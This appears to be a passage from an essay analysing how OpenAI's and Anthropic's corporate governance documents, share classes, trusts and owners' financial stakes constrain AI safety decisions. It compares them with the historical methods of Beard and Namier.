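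The Foundation's Class N shares give it power over the Group's directors, and that power backs the committee. The memorandum doesn't identify who else can remove a director, the gap that Not For Private Gain points out. But it does require the Foundation to approve any new stock that can vote on the election of directors, except for some issues of Class B stock. That exception would be unnecessary if Class B stock had no such vote, so its holders may well be the other people who can remove directors.

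The Foundation can use its Class N shares at any time and for any reason, and it could replace the whole board of a company that refused to slow down. But its approval rights last only as long as it holds the shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the rights of Class N, and before moving either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto it, however, and would have to go to court to stop it.

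None of these terms specifies how much safety could cost shareholders, but OpenAI's earlier structure capped investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors could receive up to 100 times the value of their original holding, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. Investors could therefore calculate the most they would give up for the mission. The restructuring removed the cap, and the cost of safety to shareholders now depends on what the committee and the directors decide.

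### Anthropic's purpose and the Trust

The public benefit purpose in Anthropic's 2021 certificate was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026), who read copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware, found that every later version up to 2024 instead had "for the long term benefit of humanity", and the 2026 filings keep that wording. A follower of Namier might notice that "long term" was a favourite phrase among effective altruists, though many other people use it too. Neither wording mentions safety, so any duty to be careful has to come from the word "responsibly".

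The purpose also has no priority over profit. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic's directors may therefore delay a model for safety reasons at shareholders' expense, but they don't have to. Delaware's statute protects their decision if it is informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

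Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people harmed by a model can't sue under this rule unless they own stock. The statute requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company between them or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, 2% is worth $30 billion. Now that the company is listed, about 24,000 shares at the offering price are enough. Selling shares to the public therefore made the balance far easier to enforce in court, though critics usually treat the sale as a threat to the mission.

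Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company's progress towards its purpose under five headings, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. It closes with comments from the Trust. This reading of the purpose is more demanding than anything in the certificate, but the company chose the headings and could choose different ones next year.

The Trust's power comes from its Class T share. According to the S-1, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who will be a majority of the board's "authorized members". "Authorized" refers to the total number of board seats, including vacant ones.

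*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes how the board was chosen shortly before the company went public. The Trust chose four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders chose two (Dario and Daniela Amodei) and holders of preferred stock chose one. One of the Trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The certificate then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so the trustees had in effect given him the casting vote by leaving the seat vacant for several months.

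Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trustees can't stop a release themselves. They have to find directors who will, and those directors must still balance safety against profit. Under the S-1, the Trust's job is to help ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its goals", which is a weaker duty than putting safety first. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the Trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety.

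The 2024 certificate phased in the trustees' board majority. The final date was 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, according to the definition reproduced in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a discussion of the document. Raising that much money could therefore bring the trustees' majority forward. This is hard to explain as a concession to investors, who usually gain seats as they put in money.

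The certificate also entitled the Trust to advance notice of some actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The 2024 version gave the trustees five calendar days' notice of a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, whereas California's attorney general gets 21 for a change of control at OpenAI. Notice burdens shareholders very little, and it is useful only if the trustees can persuade or replace enough directors before the time runs out.

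### Class F, Class E and the power to override the Trust

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that the amendment added third-quarter accounts and a fresh copy of the certificate but made no substantive change to the governance structure. On the cover page of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic moved the planned authorisation of Class E, the employees' stock, from "upon the completion" of the offering to "immediately prior to" completion. The lawyers may only have been correcting the wording, but the new timing puts the employees' class in place before any member of the public becomes a shareholder. The registration took effect on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and the sale closed two days later.

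Class F, the founders' share, was also due to come into existence just before completion. Its terms do not mention safety. It works as a safety provision only if the founders want to put safety first and use it to stop investors from outvoting them. Nobody outside the founders' company can make them use it that way. They could instead use their 50.1% to elect directors who care only about revenue, except in the seats that the Trust fills.

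Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. By Fried and Reiter's reasoning, such a founder would bear very little of the loss from a costly safety decision and would be freer to impose it on everyone else. But the founder would also gain very little from a reckless decision. Class F therefore weakens the link between the founders' money and their votes, so its effect on safety depends on what they believe.

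If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei. In a deadlock, he would therefore have more influence than his own shares give him.

In 2023, Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Since then, people have disputed whether anyone can overrule the Trust. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

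AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that under the 2024 certificate, changing the clauses on the Trust required a special stockholder vote and the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five with three directors from the Trust, 75% means four votes, so at least two of the Trust's directors would have to agree. On a board of seven with four from the Trust, it means six votes, including at least three from the Trust's directors. The arrangement was therefore fairly well protected against investors who wanted to cancel it.

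The Trust owns the Class T share and is governed by a separate trust agreement. Anyone who can amend that agreement can also change what the trustees do with the share, without amending the certificate. loops found no clause in the September 2026 certificate that let shareholders override the Trust, and converting Class T into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. Any power to dismantle the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

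Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the S-1. Mowshowitz read the S-1 closely and concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees probably vote through their Class E stock, since it exists only to vote on "certain limited matters" and the co-founders can't hold it. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses the stock.

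If that is right, founders who want to overrule the trustees need the support of their own staff, but no longer that of Amazon or Google. This is some protection, because many people join Anthropic for its stated mission and might refuse to help weaken it. But the founders hire and promote these people, and the OpenAI crisis of 2023 suggests that employees side with a popular chief executive against the board. Neither the founder-control explanation nor the conviction explanation predicted this rule exactly. Founders who wanted only control would have reserved the override for themselves, and founders who wanted to bind themselves would have given the veto to people whose careers they don't decide.

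An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose instead, so someone else needs the right to enforce the trust agreement. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough have that right. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman recalled worrying that this was a loophole. An independent person had since told him that it is normal in Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules, but he had not verified this and was still somewhat suspicious. Even so, only those whom the trustees are supposed to restrain can take them to court, and no public official has a role like Bonta's.

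### Policies that a board can rewrite

The most detailed safety commitments are in two policies separate from these documents, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They set out which dangerous abilities the companies test for and what the companies will do if they find them, and they are far more specific than any clause in either company's certificate. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches "critical" capability in areas such as cyberattack until it has suitable safeguards.

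But the companies wrote these policies and can rewrite them without the consent of shareholders, trustees or a regulator. Under Anthropic's policy, the board approves changes in consultation with the Trust, but the trustees can't veto them. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended S-1 that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic wrote both that definition and the extra safety rules that apply once it is met.

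A policy can be easy to amend and still have force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it departs from this framework. A company policy backed by a statute can therefore be easier to enforce than the 2018 Charter, even though it is also easy to replace. But a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is weak evidence against an explanation based on self-interest, because the company kept the power to withdraw it.

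### Rating the clauses

The ratings below measure how far each clause could restrain the people who run the company. A trigger is strong if an outsider could tell when the clause applies. The other strong ratings mean that someone other than founders and managers can use the clause, that an outsider can enforce it in court, or that nobody can change it without independent consent. A high cost means the clause could stop a major product or replace the people selling it. The entry for advance notice describes Anthropic's certificate as it stood before the company went public.

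| Clause | Trigger | Who may act | Who can enforce | Who can amend | Cost to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: nonprofit purpose | Weak: no particular event | Partial: Foundation's directors | Strong: attorneys general | Partial: Foundation's board, under state supervision | High |
| OpenAI: promise to stop and assist | Partial: an example, but nobody to judge it | Weak: nobody named | Weak: attorneys general can insist on publication | Weak: probably OpenAI alone | High |
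| OpenAI: mission-only rule | Partial: "safety and security" has no public definition | Partial: Group's directors | Partial: attorneys general, who must prove motive | Partial: Group's directors and shareholders, perhaps the Foundation | High |
| OpenAI: committee's power over releases | Partial: clear for releases, unclear for testing | Strong: committee of the Foundation | Strong: Foundation and attorneys general | Partial: both boards, with notice to the state | High |
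| OpenAI: Class N | Strong: usable at any time | Partial: Foundation's board, which largely overlaps with the Group's | Strong: Foundation and attorneys general | Partial: Foundation, with notice to the state | High |
| Anthropic: public benefit purpose | Weak: no particular event | Partial: directors, most of them the Trust's choice | Partial: shareholders with enough stock | Partial: directors, then a vote the founders control | Low |
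| Anthropic: Class T | Strong: usable at any time | Strong: trustees without a stake | Partial: the Trust, the company and large shareholders | Partial: Trust must agree, but others can override it | High |
| Anthropic: advance notice | Strong: named events | Partial: trustees, through directors | Partial: the Trust | Partial: as for Class T | Low |
| Anthropic: Class F | Strong: any general vote | Weak: founders | Weak: nobody can require its use for safety | Partial: directors and founders | Depends on the founders |
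| Anthropic: Class E | Partial: "limited matters" | Partial: employees | Weak: nobody can require its use for safety | Partial: directors, founders and employees | Depends on the vote |

OpenAI's committee gets only "partial" for amendment because its power rests on several documents, which are protected from change to different degrees. The Foundation's board passed the 2024 resolution and could pass another. The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the Group. Their boards have nearly the same members, so mostly the same people would be agreeing for both sides if they weakened the contract, though they would have to send any material amendment to the attorney general.

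The memorandum gives better protection. Under it the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, and OpenAI can't withdraw from the memorandum on its own. If the boards abolished the power outright, Bonta could sue them and would have a good case.

The next sentence of the memorandum is more permissive. It requires "advance notice" of material changes to the committee's authority, which implies that OpenAI can make some. It doesn't require the attorney general's consent or specify how many days' notice OpenAI must give. The directors might limit the committee to delaying a release for thirty days, then argue that it still has the power to halt one. They could also leave the text alone and appoint more agreeable members. The rating would be "strong" if changes required the attorney general's written consent, and "weak" if the boards could abolish the power without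 telling anyone.

### Texts that remain unpublished

Some of these ratings could change if the companies released more documents. OpenAI has kept back more than Anthropic:

- The board resolution of September 2024, which defines what the Safety and Security Committee may do.
- The contract giving the committee its approval right. It would settle whether the right covers training and testing or only releases.
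- The Support and Services Agreement, under which the Group must give the Foundation staff, technology and other resources free of charge. A committee of part-time directors can't supervise much without them.
- The conflict-of-interest policy. The Group's board decides for itself which of its members count as independent, and outsiders can't check the standard it uses.

The gaps at Anthropic are mostly in its agreements with investors. The September 2026 certificate refers to a Voting Agreement, which loops thought might bind the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no document called a Voting Agreement. Anthropic has also blacked out large parts of its contracts with suppliers that have invested in it, including the revenue targets to which Google can tie $30 billion of funding. If Anthropic delayed a model and missed a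 target, it could lose funding as well as sales. Because the targets are blacked out, outsiders can't work out the full cost of a safety decision.

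## Property records: what the members owned

To work out what a safety clause might cost its drafters, a historian needs to know what they owned. Beard searched the Treasury Department's surviving records for the 55 men who had attended the Convention. Under Hamilton's 1790 plan for the national debt, people exchanged old government certificates for new federal securities at loan offices, where clerks recorded their names and the amounts.

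Beard added whatever else he could find, including census returns, wills, lists of bank subscribers and admiring biographies, and wrote an entry on each delegate in alphabetical order. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina, for instance, had a large legal practice among Charleston's merchants, numerous tenants in the city, 45 slaves and more than $10,000 in public securities. Beard then sorted the delegates by kind of property. He was most interested in what he called personalty, which normally means wealth other than land and buildings, but he also counted land bought as a speculation.

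| Kind of property | Delegates who had it, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Public securities | 40 |
| Money lent at interest | At least 24 |
| Slaves | At least 15 |
| Land held for speculation | At least 14 |
| Trade, manufacturing or shipping | At least 11 |

Many delegates had several of these. Beard counted 24 of the 40 security holders as large, using a threshold of about $5,000, while some of the others had only a few dollars' worth. He found no delegate whose own economic interests were those of a small farmer or a mechanic. He estimated that at least five-sixths of the delegates had a direct personal interest in the outcome.

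Some of Beard's entries rest on little evidence. He admitted that his search for William Paterson's later interests was "by no means extensive", and he found nothing. Delaware's records were incomplete, so he couldn't trace what became of the certificates that George Read had bought in 1779. Other entries are probably wrong. FEE, an American free-market foundation, points out that Daniel Jenifer of Maryland, one of Beard's 24 large holders, had no public securities. Correcting that entry would only reduce the 40 holders to 39, and one error is weak support for FEE's claim that Beard wilfully distorted his evidence.

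### The dates in the ledgers

Robert Brown made a more damaging criticism in *Charles Beard and the Constitution* (1956). The clerks recorded securities when people exchanged them, at least three years after the Convention ended. A delegate might have bought his in the meantime, perhaps because the Constitution had made them a good investment. The ledgers therefore can't establish what anyone owned in the summer of 1787.

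Several of Beard's own entries rely on records made years after the Convention opened in May 1787, so they don't establish what the members owned at the time. George Wythe handed in his certificates in March 1791, and Hugh Williamson's securities appear in the books that December. The figure for George Washington comes from a list of property attached to his 1799 will. Caleb Strong of Massachusetts exchanged certificates that the government had issued by May 1787, but even he may not have owned them then, because he could have bought them from somebody else at any time before the exchange in September 1791.

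Answering Brown would require dated evidence of what a delegate owned and what he expected to happen to it. Beard had something close to this for Williamson, who speculated in western land. In June 1788, while the states were still voting on the Constitution, Williamson told Madison that an effective federal government was bound to raise the value of his land. In the same sentence he denied that private interests had biased his opinions. The letter shows that he had worked out that he stood to gain, but no property record could establish whether this affected his vote.

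In *We the People* (1958), Forrest McDonald attacked the comparison between the two sides. He investigated the property of the delegates at Philadelphia and of the men who voted at the state conventions, nearly 2,000 people. According to Graber, he found that the differences between supporters and opponents of the Constitution "were negligible". There were as many security holders among the opponents as among the supporters. McDonald also found that farmland was the delegates' most important kind of property, and that about a quarter of them had voted in their state legislatures for paper money or debtor relief, measures that Beard thought they had gone to Philadelphia to stop.

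Beard's theory doesn't fit some of the wealthiest delegates. The historian Woody Holton notes in Commonplace's *Lionizing the Beard* that George Mason, one of the largest creditors at the Convention, and Elbridge Gerry, one of the largest bondholders, both opposed the Constitution. Six delegates refused to sign or left early and then fought ratification: Gerry, Mason, John Lansing, Luther Martin, John Mercer and Robert Yates. All of them but Yates are among the 40 delegates Beard lists as security holders. That is 83%, compared with 71% of the other 49 delegates. The numbers are too small to show that owning securities made anyone oppose the Constitution, but they also don't show that it made anyone support it.

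The historian Gordon Wood, whom Graber quotes, called Beard's idea "so crude that no further time should be spent on it". That seems too harsh, since economists have since reexamined the question with better data.

Holton's essay for Commonplace also suggests why a list of assets can mislead even when every entry is correct. Madison owned almost no personalty, but he wanted to borrow. Jefferson tried to raise a loan for him in Paris but failed because lenders expected a Virginia court to side with the debtor. Madison therefore stood to gain from a constitution that protected creditors, although he wasn't one. Beard left out would-be borrowers like Madison. He also left out taxpayers in states without a port, who had a financial reason to support the Constitution because a federal tax on imports would reduce their direct taxes.

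Even a complete list of the members' interests wouldn't connect them to particular clauses. In *The Constitution*, an essay written around 1958, the historian Henry Steele Commager accepted for the sake of argument that Beard was right about the delegates' property, but complained that Beard never made clear where the text reflects it. The Constitution forbids the states to issue paper money or impair contracts, as creditors would have wanted. But the delegates did not prohibit the national government from doing either, even after Gouverneur Morris warned them that "the Monied interest" would oppose the plan if they left paper money possible. Commager is right that someone has to show which clause a particular holding explains, though he asks too much if he expects creditors to have won on every point.

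Beard recognised a further difficulty. In a footnote that History News Network reproduces, he wrote that the national government could not have succeeded under any policy except Hamilton's, which paid the security holders in full. If so, a delegate with no securities had good public reasons to want the same policy as a delegate who held many.

### What Anthropic's founders own

Anthropic's S-1 is a far better source than Beard's ledgers because it includes a dated table of the shares held by directors, senior executives and large owners. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the founders' holdings as of 30 September 2026. Among them, Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, had the most shares, 244.2 million, worth $20.3 billion at the offering price of $83. Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, had the fewest, 231.8 million, worth $19.2 billion.

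The first version of the S-1 gave no total number of shares, so Lichtenberg estimated it from the roughly 846.8 million shares that Anthropic had put into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic described these as 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, which also counts the shares that would be created if staff used their options and lenders converted their notes. Dividing 846.8 million by 0.05 gives about 16.9 billion shares. By this estimate, each founder owned about 1.4% of the company, and the seven together owned 1.69 billion shares, or almost exactly 10%.

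Press reports value the company very differently because they count different shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites a smaller count from a later amendment, 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, which excludes options and unvested stock awards. At $83 a share, that makes the company worth $1.09 trillion. Adding the roughly 800 million new shares in the offering to the fully diluted count gives about 17.7 billion shares, worth $1.47 trillion, which is probably the source of the widely reported $1.5 trillion. Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) gives $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, when the price was $97.17, which matches the smaller count. By that count, each founder owns nearer 1.9% of the company than 1.4%.

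Either way, the founders own roughly a tenth of the shares but hold, through Class F, just over half of the general vote. Fried and Reiter's reasoning about controlling founders can be applied to these figures. If the founders supported a delay that reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion, each of the seven would lose about $1.4 billion, or about $10 billion together, and everyone else would lose $90 billion.

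Beard's method is of little use for explaining differences between the founders. The delegates he studied held securities worth anywhere from a few dollars to more than $100,000, so he could ask whether the large holders behaved differently from the small ones. Brown's stake, by contrast, is only 5% bigger than McCandlish's. If the seven founders ever split over a safety question, the size of their shareholdings is very unlikely to be the reason.

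The ownership table also omits Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since the beginning and, the S-1 acknowledges, is often called a co-founder. He isn't a member of the founders' company that holds Class F either, so his stake is unknown. Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock awards that belong to her husband, which is one of the few places where the S-1 records family and property together. At $83 a share, they would be worth at most $22 million, a very small fraction of the value of her own shares.

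Lichtenberg notes that the S-1 lists all seven founders as selling shares in the offering but leaves the amounts blank. In the version of 10 November, which Bot Mutiny examined, the selling stockholders offered 23.6 million shares in total. Even if all of those shares were the founders', they planned to sell only 1.4% of their holdings. Nearly all their wealth would stay in Anthropic, so a fall in the share price would hurt them.

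### Pledges, trustees and staff

At the offering price, the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth are worth about $112 billion, or $16 billion per founder. A follower of Beard might want to subtract this amount from the founders' economic interests.

A pledge to donate wealth does not necessarily remove a founder's financial motive. Someone who intends to spend $16 billion on curing diseases still has a strong reason to prefer $16 billion to $8 billion. The pledge probably makes personal luxury a less plausible motive, but a founder who believes that the donations will save lives might find it easier to justify a risky launch, because the launch would pay for donations as well as personal spending.

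Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. He no longer owns these shares, but he still votes them. They make up less than 2% of the 245 million shares listed under his name. The rest of his pledge depends on what he does later.

Anthropic's S-1 calls its trustees "financially disinterested", a standard that few of the delegates at Philadelphia could have met. The standard is narrower than it sounds, because a trustee without shares may run or advise a charity that could receive some of the $112 billion the founders have to give away. Nothing suggests that any trustee has traded a vote for a donation. But like Madison, a trustee can have a financial interest in a decision without owning anything whose price depends on it.

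Anthropic's staff have more at stake than its founders. Cameron reports that employees had options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. After subtracting the cost of exercising the options, these holdings were worth about $235 billion at the offering price. The company had around 5,300 employees at the end of September. One outside estimate, based on a model rather than individual records, is that nearly all of them became millionaires on paper and that 600 early employees now have more than $100 million each.

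These figures matter because, on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders need the employees' support to overrule the Trust. If the trustees backed a long delay, they would be asking employees to accept a large fall in their own wealth, and the employees would then have to decide whether to protect the trustees who had caused it. Beard studied this kind of situation, in which the people with the deciding vote also hold the securities.

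### OpenAI's owners

The evidence about OpenAI is much patchier. Its S-1 is still confidential, so outsiders have to combine testimony, tax returns and press reports, which cover different people at different dates.

Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The nonprofit's tax return lists his pay for that year as about $76,000. OpenAI disclosed that he had a small indirect interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to head. He received no shares in the October 2025 restructuring either. A list of holdings like Beard's would therefore show almost nothing for the most powerful person at the company. Beard similarly placed Hamilton among the minor holders.

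Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, more than any of Anthropic's founders had at the offering price. He was testifying at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, but he confirmed in a deposition the following year that he still had a financial interest in the company and that it had grown in value since he left.

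Sutskever is the closest parallel here to Elbridge Gerry. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman, which endangered an imminent sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. He changed his mind within days, which weakens the example, but his first vote went against his financial interest.

OpenAI used to limit its directors' financial stakes in the business. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and that only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In 2023 the company added that its independent directors owned no equity. The rule was fairly strict, which suggests that whoever wrote it took Beard's suspicion seriously. But it covered only stakes in OpenAI, and a director without a stake can still make money from OpenAI's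 business.

### Outside investments and directors' companies

OpenAI has made or reportedly considered deals with three companies in which Altman had a personal stake. In 2019 it signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy $51 million worth of chips from Rain, a start-up in which he had invested. In 2021 Altman put $375 million into Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and by 2024 the press was reporting that OpenAI might buy power from it. Reddit's prospectus of early 2024 attributed almost 9% of the company to Altman and entities connected with him. That May, OpenAI agreed to pay for access to Reddit's posts.

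OpenAI has answered that other people handle such deals. When it announced the Reddit agreement, it disclosed Altman's shareholding and said that its chief operating officer had led the work and its independent directors had approved it. Altman reportedly stayed out of the Helion talks. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he arranged a particular contract for his own benefit, but a weaker one to a follower of Beard, who would point out that chips, electricity and data all become more valuable if OpenAI grows quickly. Altman can't step aside from every decision about how fast the company should grow, because making those decisions is most of his job.

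Several outside directors run companies that buy from OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo is chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service sells access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis of 2023, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents partly on OpenAI's models. He has said he will step aside where the two companies' interests overlap. Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, which signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI in 2025, and David Vélez runs Nubank, which uses OpenAI's models to help its staff and serve customers.

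Adebayo Ogunlesi's connection is on the supply side. He founded Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in power and data centres and is now part of the asset manager BlackRock. OpenAI needs enormous quantities of both, and its decisions affect the value of such assets even when it buys from other suppliers.

It is hard to say whether these interests favour more or less caution on safety. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models wants the next one soon, but it also wants a model that won't leak its clients' data. The contract is probably a small part of BNY's or Nubank's business. The infrastructure investments are easier to interpret, because a slower industry would need fewer data centres.

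D'Angelo's case shows why we should be cautious about inferring a vote from a commercial tie. His chatbot platform, Poe, depended on OpenAI for some of its most popular chatbots, so he had a reason to stay on good terms with Altman. Yet he voted to dismiss him. Some observers found a motive for that vote in the same business, because less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had announced a tool for making custom chatbots that competed directly with Poe. Since the tie could explain a vote either for or against Altman, it doesn't establish why D'Angelo voted as he did. Beard's security holders, by contrast, had an interest that clearly favored one side.

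All of these directors except D'Angelo joined after OpenAI published its 2018 Charter, and D'Angelo joined the same month. Their companies' dealings may affect how they use the safety provisions but can't explain why the early ones were written.

### What the drafters could have known

Brown's objection applies to nearly all of this evidence. The ownership table dates from September 2026, Brockman's valuation from 2026 and most of the directors' contracts from after 2022, while the clauses they might explain go back to 2015.

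The value of a founder's holding in Anthropic was hard to predict even a few weeks ahead. In May and June 2026 investors bought the company's preferred stock at the equivalent of $58.90 per ordinary share, which made a founder's holding worth about $14 billion. Lichtenberg calculated in October that the holding would be worth between $27 billion and $29 billion if Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation that Wall Street was then predicting. Three and a half weeks later, it was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If professional investors could be so wrong over a few weeks, it isn't credible that anyone drafting in 2021 had $20 billion in mind.

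Some records do survive from the right years, and they support more modest conclusions.

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, so there were no shares for them to own. The financial records cover donations and salaries. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but only a fraction arrived. The tax return for 2016 shows that OpenAI paid Sutskever about $1.9 million, a lot for a charity, though large technology companies were offering leading researchers as much or more. These records fit the idea that the founders used a public-spirited purpose to attract donors and scarce staff. They don't support the idea that the founders expected to get rich from shares.

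The 2018 Charter is a slightly harder case because some of the founders had already been discussing a for-profit arm. OpenAI still had no shares when it promised to stop competing with a safer rival, but it created that arm only eleven months later. A drafter could have foreseen owning part of a business whose profits the promise might destroy. The evidence for that comes from testimony and letters, since property records can show only that nobody owned shares in OpenAI yet.

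Anthropic's founders already owned shares when they wrote its first public benefit purpose in 2021. The company raised $124 million that May, so investors thought the shares were worth something, but a start-up with no product could easily have failed. George Read is a fair comparison because he bought his certificates in 1779, when there was little chance they would ever be repaid. It would be odd to explain his purchase by the rise in their price that Hamilton's plan caused in 1790.

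The best test before 2026 is Class T, which Anthropic created when it raised $450 million in May 2023. The company was then worth about $4.1 billion, according to press reports, so a 1% stake was worth $41 million, compared with roughly $15 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of November 2026. The founders were therefore already rich on paper when they gave the Trust the power to elect directors, and they could lose a substantial amount if the trustees put safety ahead of profit. This is mild evidence against a purely financial motive. It would be stronger if the founders had known that the company would later be worth more than a trillion dollars.

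Stock options could narrow the uncertainty. For tax reasons, American companies generally set an option's exercise price at or above the share's value on the grant date, usually after getting an outside valuation. A dated list of Anthropic's grants would therefore show what the shares seemed to be worth month by month, information Beard lacked. Cameron's average of $2.91 combines grants from many dates, so it can't be assigned to any one clause. At that price, 240 million shares would be worth about $700 million. The company's older certificates of incorporation would help too, because they normally state the original price of each series of preferred stock. Outsiders still don't have a list of who owned how many shares in May 2023.

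Brown's objection is much weaker against Class F. The founders created it in the weeks around the offering, when they knew exactly how many shares they held and could estimate the price from the spring funding round. By that estimate, the seven founders' holdings were worth about $99 billion in total. This is better evidence than Beard had for almost any delegate.

It is still worth asking Commager's question of whether people with this property would have written this clause. A 10% owner who cared only about money might well have preferred to do without Class F, because investors often pay less for shares that carry little influence. The founders wanted control enough to risk a lower price. This is consistent with protecting their own positions and with protecting the mission from new shareholders. The ownership table makes greed for share value the least likely of the three motives, but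 it doesn't show which of the other two is more likely.

The table below matches each clause with the financial evidence from around the time the drafters wrote it.

| Clause | Date | Financial evidence from that time | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit purpose | December 2015 | Donors' pledges; tax return for 2016 | A need for donors and staff; no gain from shares |
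| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist | April 2018 | Tax returns; no shares until 2019 | No existing stake to protect, though founders may have expected one |
| Anthropic's public benefit purpose | 2021 | $124 million funding round | Founders owned shares of very uncertain value |
| Anthropic's Class T | May 2023 | $450 million round, valuing the company at about $4.1 billion | Founders risked a real but much smaller fortune |
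| OpenAI's mission-only rule | October 2025 | Totals for the Foundation, Microsoft and everyone else | Large stakes, but few figures for individuals |
| Anthropic's Class F | November 2026 | S-1 ownership table; price from the spring round | Founders knew what they owned and roughly what it was worth |

In October 2025, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, judging by the value of the Foundation's stake, but the published ownership totals combine staff with outside investors. A public S-1 would probably show how much the executives who negotiated the mission-only rule own, but only as of the filing date. A historian would still need the shareholder register from the month they agreed to the rule.

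## Collective biography: careers, funders and family

A shareholder register would show what OpenAI's executives stood to gain when they agreed to the mission-only rule, but not who had given them their jobs, whose advice they took or whom they had married. Namier collected such facts about British politicians, and much of the same information is public for the people who run AI developers.

### How Namier studied the Parliament of 1761

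Namier started with a complete list of the members elected to the House of Commons in 1761, including the hundreds who never made a memorable speech. He recorded each member's seat, the patron who controlled or influenced it, and the member's government post, if any, relatives in politics and sources of money. He then looked for groups, such as members who owed their seats to the same duke or had married into the same family, and checked whether the labels Whig and Tory explained anything that the groups did not. A reviewer in The Spectator (1957) admired Namier for refusing to guess and for treating each fact about a member as either exactly known or not known.

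A complete list protects a historian from being misled by colourful examples. Horace Walpole, a member of parliament and a famous gossip, wrote that the 1761 election had brought in a new crowd of "nabobs", men who had made fortunes in India. A few examples could make this claim believable, but Namier checked the whole membership. *Party, Purpose, and Pattern*, a 1961 article on Namier's critics, counts Walpole's story among the myths Namier disproved. The article also points out that Beard had used much the same technique sixteen years before Namier.

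The historian Lawrence Stone's general definition of collective biography, which the China Biographical Database's *Prosopography* reproduces, includes the further step of testing whether patterns in group members' lives correlate with their actions.

Namier's method sorted the MPs of the 1760s into three kinds. Thomas describes them as office-holders who supported every government, a small group of active politicians who led both the government and the opposition, and independents, who were the majority. A change of ministry mostly reshuffled the active politicians. They all claimed to be Whigs, so the label did not help predict who would side with whom.

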